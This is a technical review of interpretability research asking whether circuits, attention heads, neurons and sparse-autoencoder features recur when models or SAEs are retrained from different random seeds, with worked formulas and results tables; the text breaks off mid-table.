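The midpoint of two numbers on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, so doubling its angle gives their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°. Their midpoint is at 90°, and doubling that gives 180°, the position of 6. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network can get around this by using several frequencies, each with its own circle, because two numbers opposite each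 other on one circle are rarely opposite on the others.

The pizza algorithm's score shrinks by the factor |cos((θ(a) − θ(b))/2)| as the numbers a and b move apart on the circle, while the clock algorithm's score doesn't depend on the gap. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, along with a test of whether the output responds to both inputs in the same way, to classify the networks they trained. Networks with fixed, equal attention to both numbers learned the pizza algorithm, and networks with ordinary trainable attention learned the clock algorithm. Between these extremes, the switch was abrupt. Small changes in the settings or the starting weights could produce a different algorithm, and some networks ran several at once.

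Later researchers dispute that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 12 can be recovered from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a few rough regions of the number range, and several frequencies together leave only one candidate. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), by an overlapping team, compares hundreds of circuits and concludes that fixed and trainable attention lead to equivalent representations.

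Two networks may combine a pair of coordinates differently but follow the same overall plan. Researchers who disagree about whether two training runs found "the same mechanism" can therefore both be right about the formulas, because the answer depends on how coarsely they describe the mechanism.

### One family of algorithms, different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on a wider class of operations that mathematicians call groups. One example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where carrying out one rearrangement after another gives a third. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network learns such matrices, multiplies the two that belong to its inputs, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of

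ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations by θ(n), and each frequency has its own representation. The clock algorithm is therefore a special case of this method.

Networks trained from different seeds all seemed to use this scheme, but they differed in which representations they learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality. Under strong universality, every run would learn the same representations. Someone who understands the network from one seed can therefore guess what kind of mechanism the next one contains, but must still examine it to learn the details.

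Researchers disagree even about which family of algorithms these networks learn. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues explained similar networks using subsets of the group instead of matrix products. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, takes a step towards combining the two accounts. It tests the result unusually strictly, by turning the explanation into a proof that a given network must reach a certain accuracy. For the group of rearrangements of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from the earlier papers gave no useful guarantee.

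This is a rare measurement of how often an explanation holds across training runs. The other 55% of networks may use a different mechanism, or the same one in a form too untidy for the proof. The task had 120 elements and a known answer, and researchers had refined the explanation over several papers, yet it was proven to hold for fewer than half of the retrained networks.

### A hundred BERTs and five GPT-2s

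Language models have no formula to compare against, so the first studies of retraining looked at behaviour. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

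The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. The copies must have been computing different things on such pairs, a difference not visible in their standard scores.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five copies of GPT-2 small, which researchers at Stanford had trained from different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations of every neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward block) on 100 million tokens and looked for its closest match in each of the other copies. The baseline was the neuron's correlation with its best match after a random rotation of the other model's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if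 its correlation with its matches exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

Only 1% to 5% of neurons passed, depending on the model. Those that passed tended to have clear meanings, such as responding to a particular letter or kind of token. A neuron picked at random from GPT-2 will therefore probably have no counterpart in a copy trained from another seed, although that copy may hold the same information spread over several neurons. A neuron picked because its meaning is obvious is more likely to have one.

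### Attention heads in 26 architectures

The largest retraining study of attention heads is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026). They trained 26 configurations of a GPT-style model, 24 with 2, 4 or 8 layers and two with the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The configurations also varied in number of heads, training algorithm and whether they had feed-forward blocks. The researchers trained each small configuration 50 times and each GPT-2 small configuration 5 times, for a total of 1,210 models. The small models trained on 2 billion tokens of web text and the larger ones on 9 billion tokens from another collection.

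Since head numbers don't carry over from one run to another, Bali and colleagues search for each head's best match. They pick one run as the anchor and run it and another copy on the same 100 prompts. For each prompt p, head i of the anchor gives a table A(i, p) of attention weights, with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token it can attend to. Head j in the same layer of the other run gives a table B(j, p). The similarity of the two heads is

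s(i, j) = average over prompts of cos(A(i, p), B(j, p))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the tables have the same shape and 0 when they have no overlap. The stability of head i is then

S(i) = average over the other runs of max over j of s(i, j)

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the output. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally 40% to 80% of the way through the model. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing a head to match one in any layer of the other run raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern. Most heads matched one at the same depth, but the best match for a head in the middle layers was often in a neighbouring layer.

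The circuits in the IOI study depend heavily on heads in layers 7 to 9 of 12, which are in this less stable range. The Name Movers might still reappear with another seed, but the seed comparison didn't look for them, and its first-layer score of 1.0 is not evidence that they would.

#### What the score leaves out

Two heads of the anchor can be matched to the same partner, so the score favours layers whose heads resemble one another. If all eight heads in the first layer have nearly the same attention pattern, each will have a good match in another run. Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the others in its own layer and found the most distinctive heads in the middle layers. Some of the dip in the middle may therefore reflect greater variety among the heads there, rather than a lower chance that each one recurs.

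Prompt length creates a similar problem. Using 20 prompts cut to between 5 and 50 words, Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, and they attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens. But cosine similarity can fall with length even when the heads do not change. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another that looks only at the preceding token. On a prompt of n tokens, the cosine between their tables is

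√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n)

This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although the two heads do exactly the same things in both cases. Separating this effect from real instability would require a baseline at each length, such as the best match for a head from an unrelated model.

Each stability profile also depends on a single anchor run. With 50 runs, all 49 comparisons use the same anchor heads, so an unusual anchor would affect every comparison. For GPT-2 small, there are only four comparisons.

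#### Weight decay

For anyone who trains models, the most useful result is that heads were more stable across seeds with AdamW than with Adam. Adam, a standard training algorithm, adjusts each weight according to recent gradients. AdamW also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which keeps the weights from growing large. Bali and colleagues trained each architecture both ways. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward blocks, with small gains elsewhere. The models predicted text almost equally well either way.

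The researchers tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlations behind this are weaker evidence than they look, because eight of the 26 come from two-layer models, where a correlation over two points can only be 1 or −1. Seven of those eight are −1. For the two versions of GPT-2 small, which have 12 layers each, the correlations are −0.51 and −0.82. The AdamW experiment is much better evidence, because they changed the training method and kept the architecture and data the same.

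This matters for the IOI case because how consistently a head recurs across seeds depends partly on a setting that hardly affects performance. Two laboratories could train equally good models from the same design and still find that heads recur more consistently in one laboratory's models than in the other's.

Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads become more important in later layers. They switched off one head at a time, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated that drop with the head's stability within each layer. They describe the individual correlations as small and noisy. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so this result is only suggestive.

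### The same moment, a different layer

Retrained models may also agree about when a mechanism forms. Trott tested this on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, which are simple enough that even very small models should develop them. The score of a head on a sentence of n tokens is the average share of its attention that goes one step back:

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

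where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. Trott computed it on ten English stories for nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 points in their training.

At all four model sizes, the highest score among a model's heads began to climb after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

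These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once will correlate strongly. The step number also doubles between early checkpoints, so the onset is known only to within about a factor of two, though that is still a narrow window in a run of 143,000 steps.

The heads' position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads of this kind formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Middle layers tended to score highest across model sizes, but only weakly. Trott looked only at where the heads direct their attention and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

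In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a more meaningful task on the same nine small models. They used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which one earlier word determines what "lamb" means. They measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of "lamb" predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings are. They also measured how strongly each head attended from "lamb" to the word that determines its meaning.

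The fit with human ratings changed sharply at similar points in training in all nine seeds, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The most attentive head was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

The two findings are less independent than they seem. The word that settles the meaning always comes directly before "lamb", so a head that looks one token back will score well on both tests. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb" in the default 14-million-parameter model, their top-scoring head, 3.2, attended mostly to "of". Only one head in that model, 3.1, kept attending to "friendly". They also switched off heads 3.1 and 3.2 in the default model, and this reduced its fit with human ratings more than switching off other heads in the same layer did. They did not repeat either experiment on the other seeds,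 so for those seeds the evidence shows only that a head with the right attention pattern appears at the expected time, not that the model relies on it.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compare seeds without matching heads. They trained four seeds of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads. For every token, they estimated how small changes to each head's weights relate to the model's prediction of that token, then drew a two-dimensional map that places tokens with similar profiles close together. Tokens of the same type, such as numbers or word endings, landed in similar regions for all four seeds. But they compared the maps by eye, and in their main model a single direction, roughly the average over heads, accounts for about 95% of the variation, so it is not very surprising that the maps have similar outlines.

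### The same information in rotated coordinates

Individual heads vary a lot between runs, yet the retrained models predict text about equally well, possibly because the heads contribute differently but their outputs add up to similar totals. Bali and colleagues compared the residual stream between runs and found it more stable than the heads in every architecture. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which computes the similarity between every pair of activations within each model, then measures how well the two tables of similarities agree. A CKA of 0.9 for the residual stream is not directly comparable to a cosine of 0.7 for a head, because the two scores are on different scales.

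Rotating all the activations in one model together also leaves CKA unchanged. This is sensible because the residual stream has no natural axes. If every component wrote rotated vectors and every component reading them undid the rotation, the model's output would stay the same, apart from small effects of its normalisation steps. Two training runs could therefore hold the same information in unrelated coordinates.

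McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Given activations X₁ and X₂ of two seeds on the same text, he looked for the rotation R that brings them closest together:

R = the orthogonal matrix that minimises ‖X₂R − X₁‖

Then he applied an SAE trained on the first seed's model to the second seed's model. He measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Explained variance was below zero in most layers without the rotation, and rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 with it.

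The rotations themselves looked random. The distance of a rotation from the identity matrix satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·trace(R)

and a random rotation in d dimensions has a trace close to zero, so the expected distance is about √(2d). For d = 512 that is 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. Independent random starting weights would lead one to expect this. Its practical consequence is that a probe or any other direction found in one copy of a model can't be applied to another copy as it stands.

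Good reconstruction is weaker evidence that the two seeds share features. In a much smaller model that McCann trained on matching brackets, the SAE reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance almost as well (0.94 to 0.98) as the rotated activations (0.98 to 0.99). In Pythia, the average correlation between the features' activity on the same text rose from under 0.1 before the rotation to only 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The rotation therefore recovers much of the shared structure, but far from all of it.

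Another of his results is hard to reconcile with the explanation. SAEs trained separately on different seeds had features pointing in nearly the same directions, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, even with no rotation applied. If a random rotation separated the two models, the best match among 4,096 features in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and kept much of them, which would make them look alike regardless of what the models had learned. The paper has a single author, and it would be worth having someone else repeat this comparison before relying on it.

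### Models that nobody trains twice

The largest model in these retraining experiments had 410 million parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and developers rarely train one twice. There is no direct evidence about how much a frontier model's internals would change with another seed.

Extrapolating from the small models is risky because the available trends point in different directions. Bali and colleagues found that the shape of heads' attention patterns varies more in deeper models, but their 12-layer models also differ from the smaller ones in training data and number of runs, so depth may not be the only cause. Trott found that models of different sizes agree more closely on when attention patterns appear if both models are larger. Because these trends concern different properties, both could continue, or neither.

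Frontier models, unlike the Pythia and GPT-2 models, also go through further stages of training to follow instructions and solve problems. This kind of later training can by itself produce large differences that a standard test misses, as it did in the hundred BERT copies. It also takes much less compute to repeat, so a developer who can't afford a second full training run could repeat the last stage from several seeds and check whether a mechanism survives. This would leave out any variation that comes from the first stage.

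Trott considers the objection that the question is too hard to study because seeds are unavailable for most models. He concedes the difficulty and adds that existing models reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they aren't a representative sample of possible models. But he argues that the question still matters, and points to open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Another objection is that if circuit discovery becomes fast and automatic, researchers can run it again on every new model. He answers that they would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits differ.

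The second objection is stronger for safety work than for science. Someone checking a model before release needs to know how that model works and has little interest in a second copy that nobody will deploy. Retraining matters when the developer replaces the model and wants to keep the same monitoring tool. In the nine small Pythia models, a monitor attached to the layer 3 head that attends to "marinated" would have been in the wrong layer in about half the copies.

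## Sparse autoencoders trained again from another seed: how many features recur

Retraining an SAE takes far less compute than retraining the language model it is used to analyse, so researchers can keep one model, train several SAEs on the same activations from different starting weights, and count how many features the SAEs share. Any differences then come from the SAE training, because the model stays the same.

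Early results were reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared standard SAEs for GPT-2 small with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to leave the model's final predictions unchanged when their reconstructions are put back into the model. A variant is also trained to keep the activations of later layers close to their original values.

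For each feature, the researchers looked for the most similar one in an SAE of the same type trained from another seed. The standard SAEs and the variant learned similar features from the two seeds, but the purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same predictions. Seed variance seemed to be a minor concern for the standard type, which most researchers used. Other early work also found that over 90% of features in SAEs for GPT-2 recurred.

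### Deciding whether two features are the same

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a different conclusion. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. These were TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing feature activity as the basic version does.

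Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. The numbering of features is arbitrary, as with attention heads, so researchers have to match features across seeds by the similarity of their vectors.

Braun and colleagues matched each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, which allows two features to claim the same partner. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two small SAEs have these cosine similarities:

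| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Feature A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so both seem to recur. The Hungarian algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A1–B1 plus A2–B2 totals 1.2, while A1–B2 plus A2–B1 totals 1.0, so it matches A2 with B2, although their similarity is only 0.3.

Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so shared features can still differ noticeably, but the best match among random directions would reach only about 0.15. According to a post by EleutherAI, their research group, the 0.7 threshold excludes over 99% of the features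 on which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

Other researchers use looser measures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the nearest neighbour and the fraction of features whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7, alongside the strict count of shared features.

The matching algorithm seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of shared features with nearest neighbours as with the Hungarian algorithm. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two methods selected nearly identical sets of features (Jaccard index 0.978). This is useful because the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory to match SAEs with 131,000 features.

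### Two seeds, then nine

Two sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M from different seeds shared only 42% of their features. EleutherAI's post gives 53% for the same experiment, so the figure is uncertain by about ten points. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia activations. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

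This figure is much higher than the first result would suggest if all features were alike. Suppose every feature had a 42% chance of recurring in each new SAE, independently of the others. The chance that a feature would fail to recur in all eight would be

(1 − 0.42)^8 ≈ 0.013

If all features were equally likely to recur, about 1% of them (420 of 32,768) would be unique to one SAE. The measured share corresponds to more than 11,000, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

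At the other extreme, if every feature either always recurred or never did, 58% would be unique after any number of seeds. The measured 35% lies between the two extremes, so some features must recur in some runs but not in others. One of many mixtures that would fit both figures is 35% of features never recurring, 20% always recurring and 45% recurring about half the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the distribution more directly by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimating each feature's probability of reappearing. When they matched features using only decoder vectors and a threshold of 0.7, 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. They describe relatively few features as lying in the middle, but by these cutoffs 38% do, so the features don't divide cleanly into two groups.

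More seeds probably won't make the unique features disappear. Paulo and Belrose fitted curves to the share of unique features as the number of SAEs grew from two to nine, and one that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero. Eight points are a weak basis for extrapolation, but the share was still high at nine SAEs, and the ninth contained about 11,500 features that none of the other eight had.

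This is a serious problem for researchers who hope to use SAEs to list all the features in a model, perhaps to check that it has no feature for some dangerous behaviour. One SAE could miss such a feature because of its starting weights. The problem matters much less for a claim that a particular feature exists. If suppressing a feature changes what the model writes, that effect is real whether or not another SAE would have found the same feature.

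### Dictionary size, sparsity, training length and activation function

Paulo and Belrose varied the SAE's settings on Pythia 160M. Overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and with more features allowed to be active at once (a larger k), and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on feature activations overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs.

The low overlap for Llama 3 8B fits the effect of dictionary size, but the comparison with Pythia also changes the model and the text, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from size alone.

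The last finding largely reconciles these results with those of Braun and colleagues, whose SAEs used the older penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. In the table, stable features recur in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable features recur in at most 5%. Explained variance again measures reconstruction quality.

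| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

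The ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable features, but they reconstruct the activations less well. With 91 active features per token, they do slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 32. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, offers a better trade-off. With 93 active features, it matches the reconstruction of a TopK SAE with 80 and has a third as many unstable features. Researchers can therefore get more reproducible features by choosing a different type of SAE, though they may have to accept more active features per token.

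Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence to the SAE's training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). They suggest that TopK may increase this dependence because a small change in an activation can abruptly switch one feature off and another on.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The 9.8% in the table comes from SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens.

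Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that sparsity had a much stronger effect. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 1 billion tokens and three seeds for each of three values of k, the number of active features. They called a feature stable if it had a close match in both other seeds. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

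At k = 256, about 69% of the features never fired, but this explains only part of the collapse, because only about 16% of the live features were stable. The model's activations at that layer have just 512 dimensions, so an SAE that can use 256 features for every token is hardly sparse and may be able to reconstruct the activations with almost any dictionary. If so, the collapse is due to an extreme setting and would not necessarily occur at k = 256 in a larger model.

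### SAEs that start from the same weights

Comparisons between SAEs can look misleadingly good if the SAEs all start from the same random weights. Another team had used the Hungarian algorithm to match SAE features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, and the matches looked good. The SAEs came from the public Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on this.

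If feature 500 points in the same direction in both SAEs before training, and training changes that direction only partly, the two versions will still be similar afterwards. A match then shows that the SAEs had a common starting point, but it may be little evidence of whether the two layers represent the same thing.

Researchers can check whether two SAEs started independently by comparing the numbers of their matched features. These numbers should be unrelated if the SAEs did start independently, so many pairs with the same number suggest that they did not.

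Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same training data in the same order for every seed. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but Lim and colleagues point out that it probably makes features easier to match. Two laboratories training SAEs independently on the same model would also use different text, so they should expect less overlap than these studies report.

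### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs to find out which features recur is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one run. For each feature, they measured six quantities:

- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires on average
- how much worse the reconstruction becomes without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- the encoder's bias, which affects how easily it fires
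- neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE

They then trained a logistic regression to separate stable features from unstable ones. Its AUROC was 0.869 at k = 64. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Crowding alone reached 0.816 and firing frequency alone 0.610.

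Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable. They had expected them to be less stable, because a dense region seems to leave an SAE more freedom in where to place each feature. A crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, but the firing patterns are good evidence that the matches are genuine. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

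The AUROC is somewhat inflated because the researchers left out ambiguous features that matched in only one of the other two seeds, and features that rarely fired. The classifier also needs labels from several seeds before anyone can use it. A classifier trained on the smallest Pythia model worked almost as well on two larger ones. On GPT-2 small it reached 0.772, but only after the researchers rescaled the six measurements to suit the new model. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. It also transferred poorly from SAEs trained on 50 million tokens to SAEs trained on 1 billion (0.697 at best).

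Within those limits, the prediction could help researchers choose which features to study. About 76% of the labelled features were stable. If the classifier's scores were normally distributed with equal spread for stable and unstable features, a cutoff that kept half of the stable features would keep only about 6% of the unstable ones, and roughly 97% of the features above the cutoff would be stable. A researcher with one SAE could start with those, but would still need to retrain it to confirm that any particular feature recurs.

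### Similar performance with different features

You can't tell from an SAE's usual quality scores whether its features would recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. One of the models they studied was Google's Gemma-2-2B. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to decide which features were shared.

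| SAE for Gemma-2-2B | Shared at 5 million tokens | Shared at 25 million | Shared at 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAEs. The average gap was 0.007 on a scale where 1 means that replacing the activations with the reconstruction does not worsen the predictions. But only 2.2% of the features were shared, a difference that a researcher who checked only the reconstruction would have missed.

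This experiment varied the amount of data and was not designed to measure the effect of the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent weights. If they shared their starting weights, the overlap with independent seeds could be even lower.

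Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same features if certain conditions hold, including that training finds the best possible dictionary and that only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its features. Because Paulo and Belrose's SAEs saw identical data and still diverged, at least one of these conditions seems to fail in practice. Either training stops at different imperfect solutions or several dictionaries are equally good, and counting shared features can't show which.

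### Whether the unshared features are interpretable

Paulo and Belrose used an automated method to test whether the unshared features are meaningless, in which case researchers could ignore them. A language model reads 40 examples of text on which a feature fires and writes a short explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to judge which of 200 new passages activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these judgments. Half of the passages activate the feature, so guessing gives 0.5.

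The average score was 0.72. Features that recurred in more seeds scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also had high scores. One such feature, which scored 0.865, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to single characters or short groups of them inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it shows that readable features can be missing from a second SAE but not how often this happens.

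Heap et al. (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores for feature explanations don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and uses. SAE features can get plausible explanations even when the language model has random weights and has learned nothing. The feature for Supreme Court citations may therefore describe a pattern in the text without playing any part in the model's computation. To find out, researchers would have to suppress it in the model and measure what changes.

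## What the features that do not recur are, and attempts to make them recur

A feature that appears in only one SAE may be noise from training, or it may be one of several ways to represent something that other SAEs represent differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by measuring how often each feature recurred across their 96 SAEs for GPT-2.

### How often each feature reappears

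Each SAE had 16,384 features, kept the 64 strongest for each token, and read the residual stream at layer 7. Gerasimov and colleagues picked one SAE as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its features i as

p̂(i) = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

As before, two features match if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of p̂ is at most about 0.05. The average p̂ was about 0.75, with one large group of features near 1 and a smaller one near 0.

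An average of 0.75 means that two of these SAEs share about three quarters of their features, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 42% and 30%. The figures need not conflict, because Paulo and Belrose studied other models, with dictionaries two and eight times as large, and required the encoder vectors to match as well as the decoder vectors.

The matching rule can greatly change how many features count as recurring. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applies a loose and a strict rule to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of features passed the loose rule, a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict one. This gap is probably unusually large, since encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs.

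The share also varies a lot under a single rule, as these results from Gerasimov and colleagues show.

| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 16,384 | 33.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 16,384 | 48.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 68.1% | 0.5% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 16,384 | 51.3% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | 31.6% | 46.8% |

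A larger dictionary doesn't always have a larger share of unstable features. In layer 4 of GPT-2, quadrupling the dictionary size cut the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8%. A recurrence rate therefore applies only to the SAE recipe, layer and model it was measured on, and neither 75% nor 30% is a general figure for SAEs.

### What the unstable features respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write explanations of the features, then counted words in the explanations that predicted a feature's activity well. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of these explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Typical unstable features responded to punctuation, words that begin with "Tro", or words that contain "cran". Typical stable features responded to the phrase "no longer" or to words about peace and calmness.

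Unstable features also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. This is only a tendency, since Paulo and Belrose found many features unique to one SAE that fired more often than features shared by all nine. In GPT-2 small, Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency predicted stability no better than guessing (AUROC 0.49), though they excluded the rarest features.

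To test whether unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues masked some of them, setting their activations to zero before the SAE reconstructs its input. They compared masking N stable features with masking 4N unstable ones, because unstable features are less active, and drew ten random sets for each N. Based on average frequencies, the 4N unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the N stable ones, so if masking them has a smaller effect, rarity can't explain it.

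Masking the unstable features lowered explained variance only slightly, while masking far fewer stable ones lowered it much more. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the researchers put the masked reconstructions back into the model. They report these results as curves, without a summary number.

This is roughly what one would expect, because SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, so every run is likely to learn the features that reduce it most. But the test measures average effects over random sets of features, so a feature that fires rarely but matters a great deal when it does would barely affect the result. A feature for some rare dangerous behaviour could be like that.

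### Different features for the same plane

The unstable features may still have something in common across seeds. Suppose that part of what a model represents lies in a plane, with activations spread evenly in all directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three features to cover the plane. Two SAEs trained from different seeds might choose these directions:

| SAE | Directions of its features | How it rebuilds a point at 30°, one unit from the centre |
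|---|---|---|
| A | 0°, 120°, 240° | 1.15 × the 0° feature + 0.58 × the 120° feature |
| B | 60°, 180°, 300° | 1.15 × the 60° feature + 0.58 × the 300° feature |

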